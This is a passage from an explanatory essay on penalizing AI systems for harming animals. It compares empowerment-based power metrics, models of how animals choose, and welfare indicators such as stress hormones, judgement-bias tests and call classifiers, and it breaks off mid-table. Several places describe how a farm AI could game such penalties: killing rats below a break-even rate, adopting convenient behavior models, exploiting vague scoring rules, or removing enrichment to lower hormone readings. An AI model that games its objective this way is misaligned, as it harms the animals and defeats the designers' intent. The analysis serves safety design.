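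A penalty with a longer time horizon could still detect the poisoning, since a dead rat has no empowerment, but only if the system predicts that the rat will eat the bait. If the system assumes that the rat knows what each food does and always makes the best choice, the simulated rat will leave the bait alone and live.

### Cages, aviaries and free range

Egg farmers have added options for hens on a very large scale. A conventional cage gives each hen less floor space than a sheet of letter paper, with no nest, perch or litter. Furnished cages add small versions of all three. Multi-tier aviaries let hens move between several levels of a house, and free-range farms also let them outdoors. Each step gives hens more options but also exposes them to new dangers.

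Hens benefit substantially from living outside conventional cages. They can stretch and flap their wings, bathe in dust, scratch for food and lay in an enclosed nest. They care about at least some of this, since they will push through heavy doors to reach a nest before laying. Exercise also strengthens their bones. Gregory and Wilkins found in 1989 that 29% of hens from conventional cages had broken bones by the time they reached the stunner at the slaughterhouse, because their skeletons were too fragile to withstand handling.

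Keel fractures, which appear to hurt long after they happen, can be more common where hens have more options. In a 2011 British survey by Wilkins and colleagues, 36% of hens in furnished cages had damaged keels, compared with more than 80% in houses with perches at several levels. The caged hens had weaker bones but fewer chances to fall or crash. But Casey-Trott and colleagues found in 2017 that hens reared in aviaries later broke their keels less often than hens reared in cages.

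Going outdoors exposes hens to foxes and hawks. Bestman and Bikker-Ouwejan reported in 2020 that predators killed roughly 4% of the hens on the Dutch free-range and organic farms they studied. Hens that stay indoors are largely safe from predators, but they miss the sunlight, space and varied ground of the range.

The best evidence on indoor deaths from all causes comes from Schuck-Paim and colleagues, who in 2021 combined data on 6,040 commercial flocks in 16 countries. Mortality in cage-free aviaries had been falling by 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points with each year of experience since 2000, and in recent years it was no higher than in cages. The higher mortality in earlier years was therefore probably due in part to farmers' inexperience rather than to cage-free housing itself. The data do not cover deaths from predators outdoors, and living hens' welfare can differ greatly between flocks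 with similar death rates.

Little of this contradicts the proof about perfect choosers. A hen in an aviary could avoid most falls by staying on the floor, and one on a free-range farm could avoid most hawks by staying indoors. But an aviary's larger flock also includes more birds that might peck her, and she can't avoid that risk by staying off the perches. Moving her from a cage to an aviary therefore changes the outcomes of her old actions as well as giving her new actions to choose from.

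A decrease-only penalty on lost empowerment would strongly discourage moving hens from an aviary back into cages. That may well be right, given how much hens value what they would lose. But the penalty would be the same for an aviary where 80% of the hens break their keel bones as for one with ramps and lower perches where few do, if the hens could reach the same places in both.

### Levers for drugs and brain stimulation

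Experiments on laboratory rats provide extreme examples of a harmful new option. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to receive small electric currents in certain parts of the brain. In later experiments, some rats pressed thousands of times an hour. Routtenberg and Lindy found in 1965 that some rats starved when they had to choose between this stimulation and food during the one hour a day when food was available.

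Drugs had similar effects. Bozarth and Wise reported in 1985 that 90% of rats that could press a lever for unlimited intravenous cocaine died within 30 days, as did 36% of those with unlimited heroin. Each rat could have survived by not pressing the lever, so adding the lever did not reduce what the rat could attain. Frequent pressing doesn't show that a rat was enjoying itself, because a drug can make an animal want more without making it feel good overall.

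Rats in early drug self-administration experiments typically lived alone in bare cages with little else to do. Later researchers gave rats an attractive alternative. Lenoir and colleagues found in 2007 that 94% of rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to intravenous cocaine. In experiments that Venniro and colleagues published in 2018, rats overwhelmingly chose the company of another rat over heroin or methamphetamine, even when they had shown signs of addiction. This preference weakened when the researchers delayed access to the companion or punished the rat for choosing it. A drug lever is therefore much less dangerous to a rat that has an attractive alternative.

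Suppose a rat's cage has a lever for food and a lever for water, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Adding a drug lever raises this to about 1.58 bits. Then adding a door to a companion, which protects the rat from the drug, raises it to 2 bits. An absolute penalty would be 0.58 bits for adding the drug lever and 0.42 bits for adding the door, while a decrease-only penalty would be zero for both.

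## Would modelling how animals really choose solve the problem of harmful options?

A penalty based on the assumption that a rat always chooses well will miss the harm done by poisoned bait. The obvious fix is to model how rats actually behave, treating them as boundedly rational, meaning that they choose with limited knowledge or accuracy and so often miss the best option. This works for many harmful options if the model is accurate and the calculation covers a long enough period. But a system that predicts animals' mistakes may also calculate that they are better off with fewer choices.

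### A metric that allows for mistakes

The metric of human power that Heitzig and Potham propose already works this way. It bases C_g, a person's capability for attaining goal g, on a behavior model, which gives the probability of each action in each state for someone pursuing that goal. The capabilities then go into the same formula as before:

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

With ζ = 2, a goal the person is certain to attain adds 1 to the sum, while one they would attain half the time adds 0.25. Heitzig and Potham's main argument for the value 2 is symmetry. If chance alone picks among k equally likely outcomes, the formula gives −log₂ k bits when ζ = 2, the negative of the log₂ k bits it gives when the person has full control.

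Their simplest behavior model is a noisy chooser with an accuracy parameter β. Suppose the option a person wants is worth 1 to them and the others are worth nothing. The model gives the wanted option a weight of e^β and each of the others a weight of 1, so with k options the chance of picking the right one is e^β/(e^β + k − 1). If each option meets a different goal, the person's power is

I(k) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]

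More options raise the first term and lower the second. The two effects balance when 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), which gives the best number of options:

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

At β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6.4.

| Options | Chance of picking the wanted one | Power of noisy chooser | Power of perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
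| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

Twenty options therefore leave the noisy chooser with barely more power than two.

Some animals may face the same trade-off. Hutchinson (2005), in *Is more choice always desirable?*, reanalyzed data on black grouse, whose females choose among males gathered on a display ground. A larger gathering is more likely to include the best males, but females are less likely to pick them out, so an intermediate size may be best. The evidence that too many males confuse females is strongest in frogs that call for mates, and in some insects even a moderate choice of foods can do harm. But Hutchinson calls the evidence on both sides surprisingly inconclusive. Few food experiments varied the number of choices without also varying food quality, and nobody had tested larger gatherings of males than normally occur.

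### The rat and the bait

Heitzig and Potham argue only informally that their system would weigh the benefits of a dangerous tool against later injury. They expect the system to hand over the tool only if it predicts that the person will most probably not come to harm. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, also requires the person to be sufficiently rational. It reports an experiment in which a simulated robot in a gridworld learned, in all five training runs, to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a person. Nothing in the gridworld was dangerous, so the experiment didn't test the argument about tools.

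The same method applies to the rat on the egg farm, which has four places to feed until the system puts out bait at a fifth. Suppose each of its possible goals is to be alive at one of these places ten days from now, ignoring the discount. Without the bait, it can attain four goals with certainty, so it has 2 bits. If the bait creates a 30% chance that the rat eats some on the way, whichever place it heads for, and dies on day five, its capability for each of the five goals is 0.7.

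| What the system assumes | Calculation | Power | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bait | log₂ 4 | 2.00 bits | None |
| 30% eat the bait, goals ten days away | log₂(5 × 0.7²) | 1.29 bits | −0.71 |
| 30% eat the bait, goals three days away | log₂ 5 | 2.32 bits | +0.32 |
| 5% eat the bait, goals ten days away | log₂(5 × 0.95²) | 2.17 bits | +0.17 |

A decrease-only penalty would be 0.71 bits with the right model and a long enough horizon. It would be zero with a three-day horizon, because a poisoned rat can still reach all five places on day three. It would also be zero if the system wrongly assumed that only 5% of rats eat the bait.

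An accurate model doesn't guarantee a penalty either. If the true figure were 5%, the metric would still rise, because the fifth place adds more to the sum than the deaths subtract. The break-even point is about 11%, so the system could kill one rat in ten without being penalized.

The penalty also depends on which states count as goals. In the version of the metric that counts every possible state, being dead on day ten is a goal, and a rat pursuing that goal could attain it by eating the bait. This adds 1 to the sum and raises the rat's power from 1.29 to 1.79 bits, which removes about 70% of the penalty.

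*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which Heitzig co-wrote, acknowledges that a system maximizing this kind of metric could game the choice of goals, and that the paper's guarantees apply to a real person only as far as the behavior model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, a problem they call "wishful thinking". For example, a farm system that saves money by using bait would benefit from a model in which rats rarely eat it.

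### Where a behavior model could come from

Heitzig and Potham suggest modelling human behavior as a mixture of habit and noisy choice, and estimating the accuracy parameter from observations. For a wild species, researchers would have to watch animals choose, and a model that fits one population may fail badly in another.

A model of how animals choose can fail badly when applied to animals with different experience, as Australia's poisonous cane toads show. According to *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*, about 40% of monitor lizards from toad-free areas refused a toad leg, although they readily ate other food. Most of the others would presumably eat a toad if they met one. Soon after toads arrive in an area, the lizards' willingness to eat them all but disappears, and it stays minimal for at least 80 years. A model fitted to these experienced lizards would predict little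 harm from toads spreading to a new area. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that crocodiles that had never lived with toads took as many toad baits as chicken baits, while those from areas with toads generally avoided the toad.

A noisy chooser is also the wrong model for many traps because, however noisy it is, it never picks a worse option more often than a better one, and real animals sometimes do. Zentall describes pigeons that strongly preferred an option that led to food 20% of the time over one that did so 50% of the time. The red-necked grebes on Polish carp ponds made a similar error. Kloskowski recorded 33 moves away from poor ponds, and 26 of them ended on ponds that were poor that year, although good and poor ponds were about equally common. A bird choosing at random would have done better, and so would one that stayed put,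 since 21 of the 40 poor ponds had become good by the following year.

The habit part of the model could represent such errors only if somebody knew what the habit was. For the grebes, it would be something like "go where the food was good last summer". Researchers needed years of following marked birds to discover that.

Average payoffs alone don't predict choices either. Bateson (2002), in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, considers a choice between three seeds every time and an even chance of none or six. Both options give three seeds on average, yet most animals tested in such experiments prefer one of them. A model that values food only by its average amount would predict indifference.

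### Whether animals learn to avoid traps

If animals soon learned to avoid traps, a behavior model would need to include that learning, and the penalty for adding a trap could be smaller. The best test of this among wild predators is *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024). An adult cane toad is likely to kill a freshwater crocodile of any size, so a crocodile that eats one probably won't survive to learn from it. The team therefore made a harmless version by removing the poisonous parts from toad carcasses and injecting the rest with a chemical that causes nausea. They hung 2,395 of these baits over pools in north-western Australia.

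Crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first day and 51% on the fifth. Fullness alone doesn't explain the drop, because at one isolated site they took 76% of the chicken baits on the fifth day but only 26% of the toad baits. In a gorge that toads had already reached, toads killed about 30% of the crocodiles in each of the two years before the training. After it, they killed 1.5% in the rest of the training year and 11% in the next. At a nearby site where crocodiles weren't trained, the death rate rose from 20% to 40% and then fell slightly to 36%.

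The study had only one untrained site, with about 22 crocodiles, and the team couldn't track individuals. Still, the drop in deaths was large, and it fits the change in what the crocodiles ate. The learning may not last. Where the team repeated the training a year later, crocodiles again took most of the baits at first, so some had probably lost their aversion.

Animals learn to avoid some kinds of harm more easily than others. They associate nausea with a taste more easily than with a light, according to *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, so they are better prepared to learn that a food is harmful than that a lamp is. In *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?*, Thompson and Portugal found that wild birds could learn to avoid prey they used to eat once it became toxic, but cautioned that a toxin may not always be a strong enough deterrent.

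Animals can also learn to avoid too much. In Caller and Brown's (2013) *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, rainbow fish that had never met cane toads learned to avoid the toads' toxic tadpoles, but became averse to tadpoles in general. Such a fish is safer from poison but has lost a source of food. A behavior-based metric could detect both effects, but empowerment would not change as long as the fish could still catch every kind of tadpole.

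### Better choices or fewer choices

A system can protect an animal from its mistakes by removing options, and this sometimes raises the metric's score even when none of the options is dangerous. At β = 0.5 and ζ = 2, the formula for the best number of options gives 0.65, so a single option is best. With two options, the animal would get the one it wants 62% of the time and score −0.37 bits, compared with 0 bits with one option. One option scores higher than two whenever the animal's chance of getting the one it wants from the two is below about 71%.

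A hen has four places to go in the house and 12 more in the yard. If she is a noisy chooser with β = 2, opening the yard lowers her power from 1.02 to 0.80 bits, even if the yard is perfectly safe, so a system maximizing her power would keep her inside. If instead she always reaches the place she wants unless a fox kills her first, and opening the yard exposes her to this risk wherever she is going, the system would open the yard unless the fox had more than a 50% chance of killing her. The system could therefore close a safe yard or open a deadly one, depending on what kind of mistake or danger the designer put in the model.

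The noisy-choice model fits this hen poorly, because the menu result assumes a single, final choice, and a hen in the wrong corner of a yard can walk to the right one. Confinement also causes harms that the metric leaves out. The British Psychological Society's *Choice and control for animals in captivity* reports that captive marmosets, which are small monkeys, show less stress when they can choose to go outside.

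A designer could guard against overprotection by also penalizing losses of power calculated for a perfect chooser. Closing the yard would then count as a loss of 2 bits, whatever the system assumed about the hen's mistakes. But removing the rat's bait would also count as a loss, of 0.32 bits, so the designer would need an exception for removing traps and a reliable way to recognize them.

Helping the animal choose well is often better. If a clearer warning cut the share of rats that eat the bait from 30% to 5%, the rat's power would rise from 1.29 to 2.17 bits with the same five places in reach. This is an advantage over empowerment, which gives a system no reason to make a trap easier to recognize. The metric would also reward training crocodiles to avoid toads, or covering solar panels with a texture that insects don't mistake for water.

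Another possibility is to make an option harder to choose by accident. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, with γ = 0.99, a system should ask for confirmation once before acting if the person it serves errs 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the person would then give and confirm the wrong order only 1% of the time. A feeder that opens only after two pecks could similarly protect a hen from slips. Requiring a second choice wouldn't protect a rat that wants the bait, because the rat would make the same choice again.

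### Harm without a mistaken goal or a lost one

Even a perfect model of behavior would miss some suffering. Suppose the bait causes a night of severe stomach pain but no deaths, and 30% of rats eat it. Ten days later, every rat can still reach all five places, so the metric gives 2.32 bits, the same as for harmless food.

The compressor on the egg farm doesn't involve a choice by the hens. If they behave as before, an accurate behavior model will predict that, and their measured power will be unchanged.

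## Which measures of animal welfare could an AI system rely on?

If the compressor bothers the hens without changing their options or choices, the farm system can detect this only through a welfare indicator. An indicator is useful in a penalty only if it moves in a known direction when an animal feels worse and the reading arrives while the system can still change what it does. Stress hormones, the most popular physiological indicator, can rise or fall when an animal feels worse.

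### Stress hormones

Animals release glucocorticoids within minutes of a fright. Catching an animal frightens it, so a blood sample shows its normal level only if researchers take the sample within about three minutes of capture. Testing saliva, urine, droppings, hair or feathers avoids this problem. *Cortisol in Saliva, Urine, Feces, and Hair* (Kovács, Orbán and colleagues, 2026) compares the first four in pigs. Saliva responds within minutes. Droppings reflect hormone levels over the hours that food spent in the gut, so the level peaks 12 to 24 hours after a road journey. Hair might cover weeks or months, but nobody has established this in pigs.

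Researchers usually validate a cortisol test by injecting ACTH, a hormone that makes the adrenal glands release cortisol, and checking that the reading rises. Repeated injections did not raise the cortisol level in pigs' hair. Tests of pig droppings looked unreliable for two decades, until researchers used one that detects the particular breakdown products pigs excrete. Even passing this check validates a test only as a measure of adrenal activity, not of suffering.

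*Measures of physiological stress* (Dantzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) compared hormone levels in undisturbed vertebrates with levels in those that people had disturbed with machines, tourism, cities or changes to their habitat. Across 59 comparisons from 46 studies, the average effect size was 0.32. Effect size here is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) within the groups. If hormone levels follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disturbed animal would have a higher level than a randomly chosen undisturbed one 59% of the time, compared with 50% if disturbance made no difference.

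The result depended heavily on the kind of sample. The effect was 0.51 in droppings, which corresponds to 64%, but only 0.09 in blood, which was not significantly different from zero. Dantzer and colleagues therefore recommend droppings, which average the hormone over a longer period.

A newer review makes droppings look less reliable. Tiemann, Fijn and colleagues (2023), in *Glucocorticoids in relation to behavior, morphology, and physiology as proxy indicators*, mapped 517 experiments that tried to improve or worsen animals' welfare. Glucocorticoids changed consistently in 38% of them, gave mixed results in 23% and did not change in 39%. Of the 84 experiments that used droppings, 58% found no effect, compared with 37% of the 306 that used blood. This doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because counting significant results ignores the size of the effects, and the experiments differed in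 species and treatment. But a designer can't assume that switching to droppings solves the problem.

*Stress in the city* (Iglesias-Carrasco, Aich and colleagues, 2020) found no overall effect of urban life on the glucocorticoids of wild vertebrates, and *Baseline and stress-induced corticosterone levels across birds and reptiles* (Injaian, Francis and colleagues, 2020) found that corticosterone did not reflect how urban the animals' surroundings were. City animals may be coping well, or the most sensitive ones may have left or died. Hormone levels alone can't distinguish these explanations.

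### Why a high or low hormone level is ambiguous

Glucocorticoids rise with excitement as well as distress. *Validation of complementary non-invasive tools for stress assessment in spotted paca* cites raised levels in black rhinoceroses kept in unsuitable enclosures, but also in hens and peccaries (pig-like mammals) whose enriched surroundings encouraged them to explore. Play and mating can also raise glucocorticoid levels, according to *Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment*. An AI system that manages a farm and is penalized for high corticosterone, a glucocorticoid, might therefore remove straw bales that encourage hens to explore.

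Lasting stress can also lower the hormone. *Harnessing the gut microbiome* describes lower levels in marine iguanas where tourists visited, and in the noise experiments the hormone rose in sage-grouse but fell in captive zebra finches. Dantzer and colleagues cite a review of chronic stress in which blood levels sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Body mass fell much more consistently, so a weighing platform by the feeder might serve the farm system better than a hormone test. Certain pollutants can block glucocorticoid receptors and might blunt the stress response, so a poisoned animal could look calm.

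Sex, season and breeding also affect hormone levels. Near logging roads, male spotted owls had raised levels but females did not, while among American kestrels near busy roads, the females had raised levels. Tourism often peaks in the breeding season, when the hormone is high anyway. Elk that people fed in winter had levels more than 31% higher than elk without extra food, so a system that tried only to minimize the hormone would stop feeding them. The fed elk may have had higher levels because they crowded together or ate a different diet.

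No threshold separates good welfare from bad. Kovács and colleagues describe a survey of six pig farms in which only 4 of 29 blood samples fell within the range most often cited as normal. Either most of the pigs were stressed or the range is wrong. Across six commercial herds, saliva cortisol did not correlate with observers' welfare scores.

Levels of the hormone are more informative when compared over time. The farm system could collect droppings for several weeks before and after it starts the compressor, and over the same period in a similar house without one. A lasting difference would be a reason to investigate, but the system would still need other evidence to tell whether the hens were distressed.

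### Judgement-bias tests

Judgement-bias tests try to establish whether an animal feels good or bad, not just whether it is aroused. In the original test, published in 2004, Harding and colleagues trained rats to press a lever when they heard one tone, to get food, and to leave it alone when they heard another, to avoid a burst of noise. The researchers then played tones in between. Rats from unpredictable housing were slower to press, as if they expected a bad outcome. Anxious and depressed people likewise tend to interpret ambiguous words and faces negatively.

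*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 71 studies of 22 species. Animals in better conditions responded more optimistically, but the average effect size was only 0.20. With an effect of that size, an animal from the better conditions would respond more optimistically than one from the worse conditions 56% of the time. The effect rose to about 0.6 when the researchers kept only the cue from each comparison that showed the largest difference in the expected direction. That figure is probably too high, because some of those differences were likely large by chance.

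Averaged over all cues, the effect was 0.37 in males and 0.10 in females, and the female figure was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the sexes was only borderline significant, but it raises doubt about using the test on laying hens, which are all female.

Researchers can validate the judgement bias test by giving animals drugs that change people's moods. *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias* (Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2020) combined 20 studies that did this. The average effect was 0.24 and not significant. Two drugs that act on the adrenaline system made animals more pessimistic, although the analysis had classed both as improving mood. Without the three studies that used them, the effect rose to 0.40 and became significant. Both drugs can cause anxiety or depression as side effects, which is a reasonable ground for excluding those studies,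 but Neville and colleagues decided to exclude them only after seeing the results.

People can also take the test and report how they feel. Davidson, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, tested 516 people online. Participants judged which way striped patterns were tilted, some of them almost upright, for a notional £4 if they got one direction right and £1 for the other. More anxious people chose the £4 answer less often, but the estimated difference between the lowest and highest possible anxiety scores was only about 6 percentage points, roughly the same as the difference between men (63%) and women (56%).

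Answers to a questionnaire on general pessimism did not predict people's choices. Davidson and colleagues conclude that if the link is this weak in people, who can describe their feelings, researchers should be cautious about inferring animals' feelings from the same test.

The practical problems are just as serious. Each animal needs training, and with repeated testing it may learn that the in-between cue brings nothing, so the cue stops being ambiguous. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* lists training and repeated testing among the method's difficulties. The farm system could train a few dozen hens and compare group averages, but it couldn't use the test to identify individual hens in distress.

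### What an animal will pay

A simple preference test, like the one in which zebra finches moved to the quieter aviary, doesn't show how much an animal cares. To find out, researchers charge a price, such as a number of pecks or the weight of a door, and raise it until the animal gives up or gets less. The elasticity of demand summarizes the result:

Elasticity = percentage change in the amount obtained / percentage change in price

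Suppose a hen eats 5% less food and visits a dust bath 60% less often when each requires twice as many pecks. The elasticities are −0.05 and −0.6, so the extra work reduces her feeding much less than her dust bathing.

In an experiment published in 2003, Cooper and Appleby used a locked door to measure how hard hens would work to reach a nest. Forty minutes before laying, the hens worked as hard to reach the nest as they did to reach food after four hours without it, and twenty minutes before laying they worked twice as hard. Researchers can validate such measures of demand by taking the resource away. For example, when mink lost access to a swimming bath they had worked to reach, their cortisol rose.

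To test whether the compressor's hum bothers the hens, a designer could connect the hen house to a quiet room through a door that is made gradually heavier. If hens pushed as hard to escape the hum as they did to reach food after four hours without eating, the hum would clearly matter to them. The result would also suggest how much weight to give the noise, which the designer would otherwise have to make up.

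How hard an animal works for something can be a misleading guide to its welfare. The effort hens made to reach a nest doubled within 20 minutes, so a test at the wrong time of day would miss most of the nest's value to them. A weak or lame hen may fail to open a door she badly wants to open. Animals also work for things that harm them, as the rats did when pressing levers for cocaine, and they can't weigh consequences they don't foresee. Preference tests are therefore better at showing what bothers an animal now than what will make it ill later.

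### Faces and calls

Langford and colleagues published the first grimace scale for mice in 2010. Observers score each of five facial features, including narrowed eyes and ear position, from 0 (absent) to 2 (obvious). Painkillers lower the scores. Damage to part of the insula, a brain region involved in the unpleasantness of pain in people, reduced the mice's grimacing but not their abdominal contractions, which suggests that grimacing is more than a reflex.

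But the mice did not grimace after nerve injuries, which may cause lasting pain, so a relaxed face is poor evidence that an animal has no chronic pain. Researchers have since made similar scales for other species, nearly all of them mammals.

Calls are easier to collect, since one microphone can cover many animals. *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations* (Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer, 2025) describes a program trained on the contact calls of seven hoofed species, including pigs, cows and goats. The researchers labeled each call as positive or negative based on the situation in which the animal made it. Negative calls tended to be longer and more variable in pitch. The program classified 89.5% of the test calls correctly.

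That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 736 of the 904 test calls were negative, so a program that labeled every call negative would have been right 81% of the time. The average of the accuracy on positive calls and the accuracy on negative calls was 83.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Separate programs for each species ranged in accuracy from 81% for horses to 99.9% for pigs.

False alarms could be a bigger problem on a farm where most calls are positive. The program correctly classified 92.8% of negative calls but mislabeled 25% of positive ones as negative. If 50 of every 1,000 calls were negative, it would flag about 46 of them along with about 238 positive calls, so 84% of its alarms would be false.

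Accuracy on new animals and new farms matters most, because a program can learn the voices of particular animals or the echo of a particular barn. Lefèvre and colleagues checked how well their results generalized by cross-validation (repeatedly holding back part of the data for testing) and by training the separate programs for each species. Neither check replaces a trial on a new farm. In *Explainable classification of goat vocalizations using convolutional neural networks*, Ntalampiras and Pesando Gamacchio (2025) averaged 95.8% in recognizing goats' emotional states from recordings made on several farms. That average doesn't show how well the program would do on a farm that contributed no recordings.

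Programs can be considerably less accurate on animals they were not trained on. Feighelstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that their best program recognized pain from the faces of new cats about 77% of the time.

Hens' calls are a promising but indirect measure of welfare. *AI-Powered Vocalization Analysis in Poultry* describes a study in which hens squawked more as heat and humidity rose, with a correlation of 0.59, which means that heat and humidity accounted for about 35% of the variation in squawking. One program detected signs of anxiety in hens' calls after vaccination, scoring 80% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A compressor's hum could mask the calls in recordings, and hens may call differently just to make themselves heard over it.

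### Health and death records

Farmers already count dead birds, and slaughterhouses record injuries and disease. These records need less interpretation than hormone levels, and a vet can check them by examining or dissecting the animals. A broken bone or an infected foot is a good reason to suspect pain, though it doesn't show exactly how the animal feels.

Mortality is a poor measure of the survivors' welfare. In a 2008 study, Knowles and colleagues scored the gait of 51,000 broilers in 176 British flocks. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of the birds walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk at all, even though farmers had already killed the lamest ones. These birds would all have counted as survivors. Mortality records can also make good care look worse, because a farmer who promptly kills birds in untreatable pain records more deaths that week than one who leaves them to suffer.

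Physical records are also slow to show harm. Noise or lost sleep might make hens more prone to disease, but any resulting deaths would come weeks or months after the system installed the compressor, and the system would have to distinguish them from deaths due to heat, infection or age.

### Combining indicators in the Five Domains model

Most specialists recommend using several indicators because each one misleads in a different way. The best-known framework is the Five Domains model, which David Mellor and Cam Reid proposed in 1994. An assessor looks at an animal's nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioral interactions, and uses the findings to judge the fifth domain, mental state. In later versions, the assessor grades both harms and opportunities for pleasure.

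Nutrition and health might look normal for the hens beside the compressor, but the assessor would have to consider noise under physical environment. This makes the model useful as a checklist. It would at least prompt an engineer who had thought only about the feeder, drinker, perches and nest boxes to ask about sound.

The Five Domains model works less well as a measuring instrument. Hampton and colleagues argued in 2023 that its scores depend on the opinions of experts, that it is rarely clear how those experts were chosen, that the model has no clear rule for combining the domains, and that few researchers have tested whether different panels reach the same result. An AI system penalized according to these scores could exploit the lack of a clear rule to lower its penalty.

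Using more indicators also doesn't guarantee a clearer answer. Kovács and colleagues describe an experiment that exposed pigs to several kinds of stress and measured three substances in their saliva. The substances responded differently to each kind of stress, so no single substance could rank the kinds by severity. In the experiments that Tiemann and colleagues reviewed, behavioral measures gave mixed results almost half the time. Adding indicators helps most when their errors are unrelated. An AI system that relied on three hormones that all rise with excitement would still mistake play for distress, but one that combined a hormone test with a record of the animals' behavior might not.

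### Counting hours of pain

Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso's Welfare Footprint method measures different harms in the same unit, time spent in pain. Researchers sort pain, including psychological distress, into four intensities called annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. They divide an injury into phases, then estimate how long each phase lasts and how probable each intensity is during it.

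In an example with invented figures, half the hens on a farm break a bone, and the first phase lasts ten days, with the hens awake for 16 hours a day. The researchers think there is a 60% chance that the pain in this phase is disabling and a 40% chance that it is hurtful. Over the 160 waking hours, an injured hen is expected to spend 160 × 0.6 = 96 hours in disabling pain and 64 in hurtful pain. The average across the whole flock is 48 hours of disabling pain and 32 of hurtful pain per hen.

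Schuck-Paim and Alonso estimated in 2021 that moving a hen from a conventional cage to an aviary spares her at least 275 hours of disabling pain, 2,313 hours of hurtful pain and 4,645 hours of annoying pain over her laying life. Their method would count every hour that the hens found the compressor's hum unpleasant.

The method's weak point is how researchers assign the pain intensities. They use behavior, injuries, responses to painkillers and other evidence, but much of this evidence is thin, and the final probabilities are judgments. The intensity categories are also defined partly by how much the pain disrupts an animal's normal activities. Disabling pain, for example, interferes with most of what the animal does. But the experiments on lame broilers and injured mice showed that loss of ability can be a poor guide to pain, so researchers may underrate the pain of an animal that keeps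 moving and feeding.

Combining the four totals into one number also requires further assumptions. Suppose the compressor causes 100 hours of annoying noise per hen, while turning down the ventilation would cause 2 hours of disabling heat stress. The compressor is the worse choice only if an hour of disabling pain counts for less than 50 hours of annoyance. The method doesn't set this ratio. Leaving it open is honest, but a penalty can't be calculated without it. The ratio doesn't matter when comparing cages and aviaries, because the aviary does better at all three intensities given.

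### Cost, delay and missing species

The table compares the indicators as a farm system might use them.

| Indicator | Delay | What the animal undergoes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones in saliva | Minutes, plus laboratory time | Chewing a rope (pigs) or brief handling | Laboratory tests |
| Hormones in droppings | Hours to a day or more, plus laboratory time | Nothing | Laboratory tests validated for the species |
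| Hormones in hair | Possibly weeks to months | Brief capture | Laboratory tests |
| Judgement bias | Days to weeks of training | Training, sometimes with mild punishment | Staff time |
| Preference and price | Days to weeks | Training and work for access | Special equipment |
| Faces and calls | Seconds to minutes | Nothing | Cameras, microphones and validation on each farm |
| Deaths and injuries | Days to months | Nothing beyond the harm itself | Low, since farms already keep records |

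Of the measures here, only camera and microphone recordings are fast enough for a system to check before each decision, but they have been tested the least on unfamiliar farms. A system could sensibly monitor sound and movement continuously and run slower tests, such as the weighted door, before making a lasting change. Kovács and colleagues suggest a similar approach for pigs, in which researchers take hormone samples when cameras show changes in behavior.

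Many animals have no usable welfare indicator. Of the 517 experiments in the review by Tiemann and colleagues, 393 were on mammals, 76 on birds, 41 on fish, four on reptiles and three on amphibians. Most of the judgement-bias studies used captive mammals. Insects don't produce glucocorticoids and have no facial muscles to form a grimace. Honeybees have taken judgement-bias tests, but a researcher has to train them first.

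The measures available to an AI system depend as much on an animal's setting as on its species. Cameras can record a housed hen every day, but a wild pheasant nearby may never pass one. Droppings can provide hormone samples from large wild mammals, but a herring's droppings disperse in the sea. For most wild fish, amphibians, reptiles and insects, deaths would be almost the only measure available, and nobody counts most of those deaths.

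## How would a penalty that combines options and welfare work?

A penalty on lost options misses the compressor's hum, while a penalty on signs of poor welfare depends on measurements that are often slow, ambiguous or missing. A designer could use both. The system's score for an action would be its task reward, minus a weighted loss of options, minus a weighted loss of welfare added up over the time it lasts:

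Score = R − λ · L − μ · Σₜ wₜ

Here R is the task reward, and L is how many bits of empowerment the animals lose. For each hour t, wₜ is how much worse the animals feel than they would have if the system had done nothing. The designer chooses the weights λ and μ. The formula is invented for illustration, since nobody appears to have published one that combines these three terms.

The objective in the vat experiments by Tong and colleagues also has three terms, but the third estimates how well the system could pursue its own random goals from the trapped person's position. The system can estimate this because it can get stuck in a vat itself. The term therefore measures the person's options, not their feelings. A farm system that did the same for a hen beside the compressor would estimate that it could reach everything from her position, so the term would be zero.

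### Weighing, limiting or ranking harms

Suppose the farm system can fence off the yard, run a loud compressor or put out poisoned bait. All the numbers below are invented. One unit of welfare loss is an hour of severe pain for one animal. The fence frustrates a hen for 10 hours at 0.5 units an hour (5 units), and the compressor bothers her for 100 hours at 0.2 units an hour (20 units). The bait gives a rat a 30% chance of 120 hours at 1 unit an hour (36 expected units). The penalty counts no lost options for the rat, because it is decrease-only and is calculated as if the rat always chooses well. The weights are λ = 1 per bit and μ = 0.2 per unit.

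| Action | Task reward | Bits lost | Welfare loss | Score without welfare term | Weighted sum | Within a limit of 10? | Rank under strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
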